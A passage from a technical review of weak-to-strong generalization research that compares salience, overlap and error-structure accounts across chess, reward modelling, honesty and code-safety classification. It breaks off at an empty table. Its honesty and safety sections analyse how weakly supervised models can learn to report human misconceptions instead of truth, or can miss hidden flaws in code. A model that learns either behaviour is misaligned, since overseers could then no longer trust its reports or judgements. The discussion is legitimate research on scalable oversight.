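Dong and colleagues' experiments with noisy labels don't depend on the overlap estimate. When they added noise to the true labels that the supervisor learned from, PGR rose on age estimation, digit classification and sentiment. So students do remove errors caused by random label noise. It is less clear how much of the gain on ordinary datasets comes from removing such errors, because the researchers added the extra variance themselves. In simulations with very little label noise, the student sometimes failed to beat its supervisor. The theory also predicts that giving the supervisor more true labels can lower PGR, because it leaves less variance for the student to remove.

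### Regularization, early stopping and scarce data

A student can also gain from stronger regularization than its supervisor used. Moniri and Hassani (2025) study this in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* using ridge regression, which penalizes large weights.

Suppose a supervisor has half as many features as labels and is trained without a penalty. If the noise variance is 1 and the true weights have a squared length of 1, the supervisor's expected error is also 1, all of it from variance. A student trained on unlimited weak labels, with a penalty that halves every weight, keeps a quarter of that error, or 0.25. Halving the true weights adds another 0.25, so the student's total error is 0.5.

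The student has the same features as its supervisor and no additional information, so it only corrects a fault in the supervisor's training. With the best possible penalty, the supervisor would have reached an error of about 0.41 without a student. Moniri and Hassani prove that a student of this kind can't outperform the supervisor if the supervisor's penalty is already at or above the optimum. A student can still beat a well-tuned supervisor if its penalty suits the task better, for example by falling mainly on irrelevant directions. Moniri and Hassani suggest that pretraining could make a student favor the relevant directions in this way.

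Early stopping works in a similar way. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies networks with a random, fixed first layer. The supervisor is a narrow network that has learned from noise-free labels as well as its width allows, and the student is much wider. Gradient training learns strong patterns faster than faint ones. After time t, the student has learned a share 1 − e^(−ψt) of a pattern of strength ψ. At t = 5, it has learned 99 percent of a pattern of strength 1 but only 5 percent of a pattern of strength 0.01. If the task lies in strong patterns and many of the supervisor's mistakes lie in faint ones, stopping at this point keeps the student from learning most of those mistakes.

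When the task's variance is scaled to 1, the student's error is at best the square of the supervisor's, so a supervisor with an error of 0.1 could produce a student with an error of about 0.01. A student that never stops training ends up identical to its supervisor, so any improvement depends on when training stops. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* finds that students can fall short of the best case on tasks that combine simple and complex patterns, because no single stopping time suits all the patterns.

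A shortage of weak labels can have a similar effect, as in Zeinalpour and Najafi's linear student. Gains can even occur in two separate ranges of label counts. Zeinalpour and Najafi then give the student more random features than its supervisor has. In this setting, whichever is scarcer, labels or features, determines how much of the supervisor's error passes to the student. If labels are scarcer, adding too many destroys the gain, whereas if features are scarcer, more labels only reduce noise.

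This explains why more weak labels always help in Dong and colleagues' formula, where the student already has more labels than directions. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) shows that, in models with random features and a penalty, the right combination of penalty and model size can make a student's error fall faster than its supervisor's as data grows.

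### Do the gains come from bias or variance?

If a supervisor's mistakes come mostly from variance, collecting more true labels or averaging several supervisors would also reduce them. Neither method reduces mistakes that come from bias. Only a student that has different features, or weights the same features differently, can correct those.

In slides titled *Understanding Post-training through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*, Dong classifies most theories, including those of Lang, Shin, Medvedev, Xue and their colleagues, as explanations based on bias. Dong argues for variance on the grounds that Burns and colleagues saw better results on easier tasks, where both models should have little bias. This argument is weak because a task that is easy for the strong model may still be beyond what the supervisor can express. Xu and colleagues found that larger students did better mainly because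 they had less bias, which supports the bias explanation instead.

Part of the disagreement is about how to define bias and variance. Medvedev and colleagues' supervisor learns from unlimited noise-free labels, so by Dong's definition all of its error is bias. But *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* analyses the same setting and averages over the random features that the supervisor might have had. Errors that change with those features then count as variance, and early stopping works by limiting them. A mistake that the same supervisor would repeat after retraining can therefore count as variance, because a supervisor with different features might not make it.

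### From frozen features to full fine-tuning

Most of these theorems assume that training leaves the features unchanged, whereas the standard experiment fine-tunes the whole model. Both Xue and colleagues and Dong and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that fine-tuning often changes a pretrained model's parameters θ only slightly from their starting values θ₀. The output for an input x is then approximately

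f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + g(x)·(θ − θ₀)

where g(x) is the gradient, which lists how much the output responds to each parameter. The model behaves like a linear model with g(x) as its fixed features, so the theorems apply to those features instead of the final layer.

Moniri and Hassani doubt that this covers every case, since Burns and colleagues got much larger gains from fine-tuning than from training a linear layer. That result isn't conclusive, because the gradient covers every layer and so provides many more features than the final layer does. But the approximation fails when a student has to learn features it didn't start with. *From Linear to Nonlinear* analyses a student of this kind, which improves by learning a new signal while training on the weak model's labels.

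The best evidence that frozen features are informative about full fine-tuning comes from Qwen-7B and its 28 supervisors. For this result, Xue and colleagues used the pretrained models' activations rather than gradients, and took them from every layer because the final layer had given worse results. So the *pretrained* representations of two models help predict which supervisors will produce good students after full fine-tuning. But the result is a rank correlation, which doesn't test whether the formula gives the right size for the gap, and Xue and colleagues chose which activations to count as the representation partly based on the results.

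## Where the accounts predict different outcomes, and what has been measured

The measure in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* can be computed without true labels, but training a linear probe for the intended concept requires them. This difference matters to developers who want to forecast weak-to-strong generalization, because they most need a forecast on tasks where true labels are scarce.

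| Quantity | What goes into it | True labels needed? | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear salience | The strong model's representations | Yes, to train and score the probe | A linear probe can find the concept |
| Overlap density | The supervisor's confidence and the strong model's representations | No | The supervisor is unsure when it has no easy pattern to use |
| Misfit | A trained student's answers and the weak labels | Not for the misfit, but the student's error also depends on the weak error, which does need them | The student can express the truth |
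| Feature-based measure | Both models' representations of unlabelled inputs | No | Training behaves as if the features were fixed |
| Similarity of mistakes (CAPA) | Both models' answers before training | Yes | The student won't learn the supervisor's mistakes later |

Overlap density, misfit and the feature-based measure avoid the need for true labels by relying on assumptions that can only be checked with true labels. Also, misfit can be measured only after training, so it can't help anyone decide whether to train.

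### Choosing a supervisor by what the student inherits

Most of the accounts try to predict the gain or PGR. Li and Cai argue that someone choosing between supervisors should look at neither of these, nor at the supervisors' accuracy. What counts is the error left after the student has learned from the labels. For a student that finds the closest fit within a flat region, as a linear probe does,

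student error = A + copied error

gain = dropped error − A

Here A is the error of a student trained on true labels. The copied error is the part of the supervisor's error that the student can express, and the dropped error is the rest.

The first two supervisors below follow one of Li and Cai's constructions. The third is an added illustration, and A is 0.2 throughout.

| Supervisor | Copied error | Dropped error | Supervisor's error | Student's error | PGR |
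|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 10.1 | 0.3 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | −0.11 |
| 3 | 5 | 20 | 25 | 5.2 | 0.80 |

Supervisor 2 is by far the most accurate, but supervisor 1 produces the best student. Supervisor 3 has the largest gain and a high PGR, yet its student is the worst of the three. A high PGR can therefore result simply from the supervisor making many errors that the student avoids.

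Combining supervisors raises the same problem. If the errors of supervisors 1 and 2 are unrelated, the most accurate average of their labels gives supervisor 1 a weight of about 10 percent, and a student trained on that average has an error of 1.01. The average that produces the best student gives supervisor 1 a weight of 91 percent, and that student has an error of 0.29. Li and Cai prove that the first student's error above A can exceed the second's by any factor, depending on the supervisors.

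All of their experiments use simulated data. In one, they generated 2,000 groups of ten supervisors and ranked the supervisors within each group, first by accuracy and then by the resulting student's error. When the mistakes were spread evenly over 60 directions, of which the student could express 15, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.70. When the copied share varied widely between supervisors, the correlation fell to 0.34. A rough calculation from the stated settings suggests that the most accurate supervisor failed to produce the best student in about half of the groups in the first case and about 85 percent in the second. A supervisor picked at random would fail to do so 90 percent of the time.

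The researchers built these groups to show that the two rankings can differ, but they do not establish how often this happens with real models. Choosing the wrong supervisor may also make little difference if the best two are nearly equal.

Unlabelled data can't settle the matter, as Li and Cai's two indistinguishable situations showed. Any procedure without true labels misjudges whether training helps at least half the time in one of them. But the number of true labels needed can be modest. When choosing weights for m supervisors, the expected excess error is at most

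v² × (m − 1) / n

where n is the number of true labels and v² bounds their average squared size. With ten supervisors and v² equal to 1, 180 true labels keep the excess below 0.05, however many features the student has. In simulations, judging whether training would help took about 175 true labels for two unrelated comparisons and about 750 for 256 of them. These results cover squared error and students whose output depends linearly on the labels, which excludes most fine-tuning.

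### Four cases that separate the accounts

In the simplest form of each account, a single factor determines the result. The accounts therefore predict different outcomes whenever one account's factor is favourable and another's is not.

When a concept is salient but the supervisor's errors are easy to copy, the salience account predicts a large gain and the error-structure account predicts almost none. In the closest experiment, Burns and colleagues wrote the weak label into the prompt, which removed nearly all of the gain. This favours the error-structure account, although real supervisors' mistakes are rarely so easy to learn.

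If the errors are random but the student lacks the concept, the predictions are reversed. The error-structure account predicts success, because random errors average out and a student with enough labels could learn the task from scratch. When 20 percent of yes-or-no labels are wrong at random, the student needs roughly three times as many labels as it would if they were all correct. The salience account predicts failure, at least with the number of labels that weak-to-strong experiments normally use.

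The early Pythia checkpoints come closest to this case. Their failure to beat their supervisor favours the salience account, but their labels came from a smaller language model, so the errors were not random. In a simulation by Yao and colleagues, a student whose initial overlap with the true direction was only 0.1 also failed to match its supervisor within 2,000 steps, but that supervisor's errors were systematic too. A better test would train the same early checkpoints on true labels, some of them flipped at random.

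A third case combines a salient concept with almost no overlap points. Shin and colleagues' training sets without overlap come close, since Llama 3 8B presumably knows a good deal about tasks such as sentiment. Their students generally did worse with less overlap, as the overlap account predicts, but the labels were also less accurate. Burns and colleagues' prompting results count against the overlap account. Five weak labels were enough for their largest models, and so few labels can hardly contain enough overlap points to teach a hard pattern. Perhaps overlap matters less as models grow and need less teaching, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to establish that.

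Finally, the student may disagree with its supervisor a great deal because the truth lies outside what it can learn. When Charikar and colleagues swapped their supervisor and student, the misfit between the two matched how much worse the student did than its supervisor. A developer who took misfit as a direct measure of improvement would have expected a large gain. Both the salience account and Li and Cai's formula predict the measured result, so it doesn't help decide between them, but it is evidence against using disagreement as a general measure of success.

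### What the chess results mean for each account

Chess is a useful test because the models had clearly learned something about it in pretraining. GPT-4's pretraining data included games between players rated 1800 or higher, written as lists of moves. Burns and colleagues also gave each puzzle as the list of moves leading up to the position, so even a model without fine-tuning could try to predict the best next move, and larger models did this better.

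When trained on labels from the smallest supervisors, however, larger students were about as accurate as smaller ones. Some students were less accurate than before fine-tuning, so the weak labels had suppressed an ability those students had already shown.

The simplest salience account does not predict this result. If success without fine-tuning indicates salience, the concept was more salient in the larger models, and they should have produced better students. One possible reply is that the pretraining games record the moves people played, while the solution to a puzzle is the best move. A weak supervisor's labels might then select a different concept, such as "the move a poor player would choose". This is conjecture, since Burns and colleagues did not measure how the models represent either concept.

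The overlap account offers a natural explanation for the falling PGR, though this is also conjecture. Capturing an unprotected piece is an easy pattern, while a sacrifice that leads to checkmate is a hard one. With true labels, a larger student can learn more of the hard patterns, which raises its ceiling. With weak labels, it can learn them only from puzzles where an easy pattern suggests the same move, and the number of those puzzles doesn't grow with the student's size.

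In many puzzles, the tempting capture is a mistake, so the easy pattern gives the wrong answer. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyses a similar problem with pictures of cows and camels, in which the cows often stand in pastures. A supervisor that relies on the background will misclassify an animal in an unusual place, possibly with the high confidence that causes Shin and colleagues' detection method to fail. In the theory behind this example, the gain depends mainly on how similar the two models' representations are, so counting types of example would not be enough to predict it.

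Error structure doesn't easily explain the chess results either. Agreement with the supervisor fell as students grew, so the larger ones were not simply better at copying it. Suppose a supervisor solves 20 of 100 puzzles. A small student repeats 80 of its moves and a large student repeats 50, but each also solves 20. The large student disagrees with the supervisor far more often but solves no more puzzles, because a position usually offers many bad moves besides the supervisor's.

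The training procedure may partly explain the difference between the chess and language results. Chess students trained for five epochs on single-move labels, without early stopping. Language students trained on the supervisor's probabilities for at most two epochs, with early stopping based on accuracy on held-out weak labels. Chess students therefore had more opportunity to learn mistakes and less information about which labels were doubtful. Repeating the chess experiment with the language training procedure would show how much of the difference comes from the task.

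### Why a chain of models helped on chess

Burns and colleagues improved the chess results by *bootstrapping*. The weak model trained a slightly larger model, which labelled new puzzles to train the next, and so on through two intermediate sizes to the final student. Accuracy then kept rising with student size, and the largest students benefited most. In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping improved results only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

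They conjecture that a chain helps on chess because PGR there falls as the gap between the models widens. On the other tasks, PGR rose or stayed about the same. The table uses invented numbers to show how this could work. In each row, the supervisor trains either the largest student directly or a chain of three students with the ceilings shown.

| Pattern | Supervisor | Three ceilings | PGR, one large step | PGR, each small step | Direct result | Result of chain |
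|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGR falls with the gap | 20% | 40, 60, 80% | 0.1 | 0.4 | 26.0% | 56.5% |
| PGR rises with the gap | 60% | 70, 80, 90% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| PGR is constant | 62% | 64, 66, 68% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 62.6% | 63.1% |

If PGR is constant, the chain still helps slightly, because its last student has a better supervisor than the original one. A preliminary experiment could easily miss a gain of half a point, so finding no improvement on reward modelling is compatible with the conjecture.

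But the conjecture assumes the relation between PGR and the gap, which the overlap account could explain. An intermediate model can use patterns that the smallest one can't, so its labels would turn some hard-only puzzles into overlap points for the next student. On the error-structure account, each student might drop some of the mistakes it receives, though a student may also copy mistakes more easily from a model close to its own size. The salience account gives no obvious reason for a chain to help if the final student already has the concept. The chain also used 50,000 new puzzles at every step, three times as many in total as direct training, which may account for some of its advantage.

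### Comparing predictors on the same data

Yao and colleagues compare a predictor with text-prediction loss, *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* compares one with model size, and *Great Models Think Alike* compares one with the difference in accuracy between the two models. These alternatives are general measures, and none is taken from a rival account.

A direct comparison of salience and overlap would be hard to interpret because the measures are not independent. Shin and colleagues detect overlap from similarities in the strong model's representations. A model that represents sarcasm clearly will place sarcastic reviews close together, and the method will then find more overlap points. The measured overlap in a dataset could therefore vary with the student model, and overlap density could predict success partly because it reflects salience. Separating the accounts requires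 an experiment that changes salience and overlap independently.

### A factorial experiment

Such an experiment could use film reviews containing 200 invented idioms, half for praise and half for complaint. Ordinary words such as "terrible" would serve as the easy pattern and the idioms as the hard one. The experiment would vary three factors:

- **Salience.** Before weak training, one copy of the strong model reads documents that use the idioms consistently. Another copy reads the same documents with the idioms shuffled between praise and complaint. A probe with true labels checks that only the first copy has learned what they mean.
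- **Overlap.** Every training set has 10,000 reviews, of which 2,000 are hard-only. The number of overlap points is either 3,000 or 100, and easy-only reviews make up the rest.
- **Error structure.** The labels are wrong on 5 percent of reviews with an easy pattern and 30 percent of those without, for an overall accuracy of 90 percent. The errors are either random or come from calling every review that mentions the ticket price negative.

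Keeping the error rate fixed within each type of review matters, because otherwise a change in overlap would also change label accuracy, as it did in Shin and colleagues' tests on real data. The experiment measures the gain on new hard-only reviews. In three of the eight combinations, only one account in its simplest form predicts a gain:

| Student knows the idioms | Overlap points | Errors | Account that predicts a gain |
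|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 100 | Follow ticket price | Salience |
| No | 3,000 | Follow ticket price | Overlap |
| No | 100 | Random | Error structure |

Half of the idioms should appear only in the test reviews. A student can't learn what those idioms mean from the weakly labelled data, so any gain on them would have to come from pretraining. This would help distinguish eliciting a concept from teaching it, which Burns and colleagues' comparison of probes and fine-tuning could not do.

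The number of weak labels needs to vary as well. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, the student's success depended on how many it had, so a single dataset size could favour one account by accident. Three sizes and five random seeds would require 120 students. The ceilings don't depend on the errors in the weak labels, so they would require only 60 more models, trained on true labels.

The researchers should also include labels from a real small model that has never seen the idioms. Its confidence scores would let them test Shin and colleagues' detection method, and its mistakes would show whether the constructed errors are realistic. They could then calculate overlap density, misfit and the feature-based measure for the same students and check which of them predicts accuracy without using true labels.

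The factors may well interact. Errors that follow the ticket price might cancel the gain only in students that don't know the idioms, which would mean that salience protects against copying the errors. If students that know the idioms copied them too, the result found by putting weak labels in the prompt would extend to a more ordinary kind of bias.

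## What each account predicts for reward modelling, honesty and safety judgements

Burns and colleagues hope that weak human supervision will eventually produce reward models and safety classifiers for systems that people can't judge directly. Science questions and chess puzzles are only stand-ins for those tasks. In the actual tasks, people would label the examples they can check, make some mistakes, and rely on the student to get the rest right.

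### Predicting which answer people prefer

The salience account predicts a good result in reward modelling if the strong model already represents what makes people prefer one reply to another. The overlap account predicts a good result if many comparisons contain both an obvious difference, such as one reply ignoring the question, and a subtle one, such as a flaw in its reasoning. On the error-structure account, the result depends on the small reward model's mistakes. If the small model favours longer replies, the strong model will probably learn to favour them too.

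Any of these accounts could explain why PGR was only about 0.1 on the ChatGPT data in 2023. Noise in the data could also explain it, since people often disagree about which reply is better. Burns and colleagues plot reward-modelling accuracy on a scale from 60 to 72 percent, so even the strong ceiling was low.

Random noise explains less than one might expect. If a share ν of the test labels is wrong at random, then

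measured accuracy = ν + (1 − 2ν) × true accuracy

With ν at 0.25, a supervisor that is right 80 percent of the time scores 65 percent, and a ceiling model that is right 90 percent of the time scores 70 percent. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 5, but the student's gain shrinks by the same factor, so PGR stays the same and only becomes harder to measure. Noise in the supervisor's training labels should, if anything, raise PGR, because students are good at removing that kind of error, as Dong and colleagues found when they added such noise.

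Consistent habits among the raters are a more plausible cause. Suppose raters reliably prefer a certain tone that the supervisor is too weak to detect. The ceiling model learns this preference from the true labels, which raises its test score. If the supervisor scores 64 percent, the ceiling 70, and a perfect judge of quality 66, then a student that judges quality perfectly would have a PGR of only 0.33, because it can't learn the raters' preference from the weak labels.

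Preference datasets seem to differ in what they reward. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one of six open datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, and tested them on others. On unfamiliar datasets of the same kind, ordinary weak-to-strong students fell an average of 6.4 points short of the strong ceiling, but weak supervision accounted for only 1.2 of those points. The other 5.2 came from the change of dataset and would also have affected a model trained on true labels. The datasets also differ in their prompts and styles of reply, so rater habits are probably only part of the reason.

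### Newer results on open preference data

The same study provides a broad set of recent results for ordinary weak-to-strong reward modelling. Llama 3.2 1B supervised Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen3 1.7B supervised Qwen3 8B. The table gives each student's gain over its supervisor, in percentage points, on new examples from the training dataset.

| Training dataset | Llama gain | Llama PGR | Qwen gain | Qwen PGR |
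|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 1.7 | 0.32 | −3.1 | −0.88 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 3.1 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 1.73 |
| UltraFeedback | 1.7 | 0.73 | −0.4 | −0.89 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 3.1 | 1.23 | 1.5 | 1.61 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 4.9 | 1.46 | 0.8 | About 10 |
| RAIL | 1.0 | 0.56 | −0.5 | −0.19 |

The Llama student beat its supervisor on all six datasets, with a PGR well above the 2023 figure. The Qwen results are mixed, and their PGRs mean little because the supervisor and the ceiling had such similar scores. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the ceiling was only about 0.08 points above the supervisor, so a gain of less than one point produced a PGR of about 10.

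The salience account can readily explain the Llama results. Both models were "Instruct" versions, which developers have already trained to act as assistants, usually using human preferences, so the concept may have been salient before weak training began. Wen and colleagues used a student that had only been pretrained, and their best human-tuned method reached a PGR of just 0.23. But the studies also differ in their data and model sizes. Repeating the Llama experiment with the pretrained-only versions would be an easy way to test this explanation.

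Le and colleagues emphasize that gains often fail to carry over to other datasets. Their results are more encouraging when the student is compared with its supervisor instead of the ceiling. Ordinary students beat their supervisors in 22 of 24 tests on unfamiliar datasets, by an average of 2.4 points across all 24. On new examples from their own training datasets, they beat them by an average of only 1.2 points. A student can still outperform its supervisor when both do badly on a new dataset.

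The group suspected that training on one dataset pulls the student's representations towards features peculiar to that dataset. They therefore added a penalty for moving away from the original model:

loss = ordinary loss on the weak labels + λ × average squared change in the activations

The change is measured at the final layer, over the words of the two replies. For the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, the penalty raised the gain from 1.7 to 3.6 points on new examples from HelpSteer3, and from 1.5 to 8.2 on Anthropic Helpful. This supports the idea that the original model contains information about preferences that weak training can damage. The smallest of the three values of λ worked best, so the student also had to be free to change considerably. The penalty doesn't always help, however. The Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 roughly matched its supervisor on Anthropic Helpful without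 the penalty, but scored 2.6 points below it when the penalty was added.

### What the AI agents' methods suggest

The agents in the study by Wen and colleagues developed methods that resemble each of the three accounts. These methods' PGRs come from chat test sets that include two benchmarks from outside the training data, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.

A method based on salience reached 0.93, and the method based on error structure reached 0.78. The salience method searches the strong model's activations, without labels, for a direction that gives consistent answers when the two replies swap places, then concentrates training on examples where this direction agrees with the weak label. The error-structure method estimates how reliable each weak label is.

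A third method, called "Overlap Density", reached 0.75. It keeps the half of the examples with the best combined score on four criteria:

- a probe on the strong model's representations can predict the weak label;
- examples with similar representations have the same weak label;
- there are many similar examples;
- the supervisor is fairly confident but not certain.

This method's first two criteria select labels that fit the strong model's existing representations, which is closer to the salience account. Despite its name, the method does not sort examples into easy-only, hard-only and overlap points the way Shin and colleagues do. EleutherAI had little success with similar filters, but it removed only 10 percent of the data and had no agents tuning the method against true labels.

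These scores don't show which account is best, since the agents adjusted every method using feedback from the test set. The transfer results are more informative. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and code, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code. The salience account would predict this failure, which Wen and colleagues attribute to the method relying heavily on the answers the strong model gave before training. Those answers were much weaker on code.

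Low salience seems to explain a substantial part of the poor result in 2023, particularly since unsupervised fine-tuning on the conversations helped. Copying the supervisor's mistakes appears to have mattered less. Stopping training at the best moment, before students had learned more of those mistakes, added only about 5 points to PGR, though that figure doesn't account for mistakes the students copied from the start. Nobody has published how much of the gap was due to rater habits.

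### Judging whether a statement is true

Suppose people label statements as true or false and are right 95 percent of the time. Developers want the student to learn the rule "this statement is true", but the rule "a person would say that this statement is true" fits the labels better. The two rules differ only on the 5 percent of statements that people label incorrectly, where the labels match the second rule.

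Burns and colleagues connect their experiments to *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows even under worst-case assumptions. Honesty, in the sense of reporting one's true beliefs, is a special case of this problem. A student that learned the second rule would repeat common misconceptions, even though its activations might still represent the truth.

The salience account predicts honest answers if truth is easier for the student to learn than human opinion. This condition is hard to meet because pretraining teaches a model to predict what people write. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* gives some reason for optimism, because a pretrained model did nearly as well on questions about common misconceptions without outside labels as with true labels. But experts have corrected those misconceptions in print many times, so the model could have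 learned the right answers from people.

Overlap can teach the student which evidence matters. If a claim is both well known and supported by a calculation that only the student can follow, the student may learn that such calculations indicate truth, and could then apply this to claims that people can't assess. However, the theory behind the overlap account treats the supervisor's labels on hard-only points as close to random, so that they cancel out. People who share a misconception tend to make the same errors, so their labels would consistently teach the student to ignore its own calculation.

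The error-structure account predicts the worst results here, because human mistakes are easy to predict. EleutherAI's Bayesian analogy gives a sense of the scale. If the student treats the labels as the truth with 5 percent random error, each label carries about 0.29 bits of surprise. If it treats them as what people would say, and can predict that with 99 percent accuracy, each carries only about 0.08 bits. Each label therefore adds about 0.21 bits of evidence that the labels follow human opinion rather than truth. Roughly 50 labels are enough to cancel a prior that favours truth by 10 bits.

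The rival rule is much harder to specify when the supervisor is a small model. The small model's mistakes come from quirks of its training that hardly anyone has written about, and the student has had little practice predicting them, whereas human misconceptions appear throughout the pretraining text. Burns and colleagues count this as one of two important disanalogies between their experiments and the problem of supervising superhuman models, and warn that it may make today's results look too good.

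This disanalogy threatens the error-structure account. The finding that larger students copy fewer mistakes comes from students supervised by small models. A larger student is presumably better at predicting people, so the trend could reverse with human supervisors. When Burns and colleagues made the supervisor's answers trivial to predict by writing them into the prompt, nearly all of the gain disappeared. The disanalogy also threatens the salience account, which requires truth to be more accessible than the rival concept.

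Consistency checks don't distinguish truth from a rater's opinion. The agents' salience-based method looks for a direction whose output reverses when two replies swap places, and its pseudocode calls the result a "truth direction". But a prediction of what the rater would say also reverses, because someone who prefers reply A to reply B doesn't prefer B to A. The weak labels then determine which way the direction points, which doesn't separate truth from opinion either.

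Burns and colleagues suggest having people label questions outside their expertise. This could directly test whether students copy human mistakes more easily than small models' mistakes. For example, laypeople could label medical claims, and experts could provide the true answers. Researchers would then train one student on the laypeople's labels and another on equally accurate labels from a small model. If the first student repeated more of its supervisor's mistakes, the results with small models would be too optimistic. The test would be most informative on recent findings that aren't in the student's pretraining text.

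### Judging whether code or an action is safe

Reviewers easily notice some dangers, such as a command that deletes files. Others, such as a subtle flaw in how a program checks passwords, might be visible only to the student. If every unsafe program people can identify contains both a visible warning sign and a hidden flaw, then all of these programs are overlap points, and the overlap account seems to predict success. But a student could label them all correctly by looking only for the warning sign.

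A linear student illustrates what determines the result. It scores each program, with a target of 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, and training finds the smallest weights that fit the labels. None of the safe programs without a warning sign has a hidden flaw. The last column shows the student's score for a program with a hidden flaw but no warning sign.

| Strength of warning sign in student's features | Strength of hidden flaw | Additional training examples | Score for hidden flaw alone |
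|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | None | 0.1 |
| 1 | 3 | None | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1 | Harmless programs with the warning sign, labelled safe | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | Harmless programs with the warning sign, labelled unsafe | 0 |

In the first two rows, the labels are perfect and every unsafe example is an overlap point. The student in the first row still misses the hidden flaw because the warning sign is more prominent in its representation and gets most of the weight. When every checkable example contains both an easy cue and a hard one, the student relies on whichever is more salient.

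One possible remedy is to collect harmless programs that delete files for good reasons, which people can do even if they can't recognize hidden flaws. If they label these programs correctly, as in the third row, the student learns to ignore the warning sign. If they react to the warning sign and label the programs unsafe, as in the fourth row, the student learns to ignore the hidden flaw. The error-structure account predicts this second outcome when a supervisor's mistakes follow an obvious cue.

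Such cues are easy to overlook when building a dataset. Wen and colleagues collected programs from several language models for their code task to avoid favouring one model's style. The agents worked out how to group the programs by the model that wrote them and found that some groups contained more correct programs than others. A safety classifier that learned to recognise which model wrote the code could do well in testing but fail on code from a new model.

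### Spurious correlations in image datasets

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* studies misleading cues by separately varying the share of *minority* examples in the supervisor's labelled data and the student's unlabelled data. In these examples, the usual cue is absent or misleading, as when a waterbird is pictured on land.

Its theory uses linear models. In the simplest case, the two models represent the background in unrelated ways and weak labels are plentiful. The gain is then proportional to

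k + M × [(test share − supervisor's share)² − (student's share − supervisor's share)²]

where the shares are the minority's shares of each dataset. The supervisor represents the background in k dimensions, and M measures how clearly it separates the two groups. Suppose k is 1, M is 20, the test share is 0.5 and the supervisor's share is 0.4. If the student's share is also 0.4, the result is 1.2 and the student beats its supervisor. If the student's share is 0.1, the result is −0.6, so the student does worse, however many weak labels it has.

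The experiments used five pretrained vision models and trained only a final layer. Three of the four datasets pair objects or animals with typical backgrounds, and the fourth pairs age with gender. Minority examples make up between 0 and 5 percent of the original training sets. Adding minority examples to the student's data increased the gain when the supervisor had learned from balanced data, but balancing only the student's data reduced the gain when the supervisor had learned from the original, unbalanced data. Collecting more unusual cases for the student may therefore reduce the gain if the supervisor has not learned to judge them.

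One of the datasets, ImageNet-9, has no minority examples in its original training set, so the background always matches the object. That makes it the closest test of a cue present in every checkable example. Students trained on such pictures still beat their supervisors on balanced test data, but the supervisors had the same disadvantage, so a student could beat them while depending heavily on backgrounds.

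The theory also assumes that both models can express the task perfectly, so the supervisor's errors come only from limited, noisy labels. A reviewer who cannot see a flaw makes a different kind of error, which more labels would not correct.

The paper proposes retraining the student on the weakly labelled examples it is most confident about, with a loss that penalises confident disagreement less. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons, with mean relative improvements of 4 to 12 percent across the four datasets. In one of the two settings, part of the benefit came from discarding a larger proportion of the minority examples. This is worrying for safety judgements, because dangerous programs without warning signs would be in the minority.

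### Supervisors on unfamiliar ground

Reviewers may also have to judge programs or actions unlike those they learned from. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* used AlexNet to supervise a linear classifier on a DINO model, training the classifier on images from places or times not covered by AlexNet's training data.

| Task | What changed | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
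| Identifying wild animals | Camera locations | 43.8% | 46.8% | 94.8% |
| Detecting tumours | Hospitals | 66.9% | 67.8% | 97.9% |
| Classifying land use from satellite images | Time | 26.2% | 25.7% | 59.7% |
| Classifying ordinary images (ImageNet) | Nothing | 54.9% | 66.8% | 74.5% |

PGR averaged 0.02 on the three shifted tasks, compared with about 0.6 on ImageNet. The tasks differ in other ways too, but the paper's experiments with corrupted ImageNet images also found large drops. In all four cases the DINO model's ceiling was well above its supervisor's performance, so its features contained much of what the tasks required. Salience as measured by a linear probe was evidently not enough for a high PGR when the supervisor's labels were poor.

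The paper's own method, RAVEN, uses several supervisors. It first trains the student on examples where they all agree, then alternates between updating the student and reweighting the supervisors, giving more weight to those whose labels fit the student's predictions. With three supervisors, average PGR on the shifted tasks rose to 0.16, and the method usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor without seeing true labels.

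These supervisors differed mainly in their random starting points, so many of their mistakes differed. But human reviewers might all miss the same hidden flaw. The examples the reviewers agree on would then include confident mistakes, and the student would learn from those examples first.

The paper also tests a shift between values. Qwen2.5 0.5B learned which chat replies are more helpful and then supervised a 7B model on comparisons about harmlessness. GPT-4o compared the resulting models' replies and gave the student a win rate of 61.4 percent, against 59.8 for the weak model and 67.0 for the ceiling. A supervisor trained on harmlessness produced a student with 61.5 percent. The shift seems to have made little difference, although the student in the shifted condition had three times as many training examples. Gains were also small in both conditions, so there was little for the shift to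 reduce.

### Fairness, robustness and privacy

Safety also includes properties that no single answer reveals. Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Trust*, tested four of them, with the 14-million-parameter Pythia model supervising one with 410 million parameters:

- fairness, measured by how much predictions of high income differ between men and women;
- accuracy on sentences rewritten in unusual styles, such as Shakespearean English;
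- accuracy on sentences altered to fool a model;
- privacy, measured by how much of its training emails a model reproduces when given the beginning of one.

They trained for each property with a method suited to it. For fairness, they penalized any correlation between a person's sex and the prediction. The table shows whether the student did better than its supervisor on each property.

| Property | Neither model trained for it | Only the supervisor trained for it | Both trained for it |
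|---|---|---|---|
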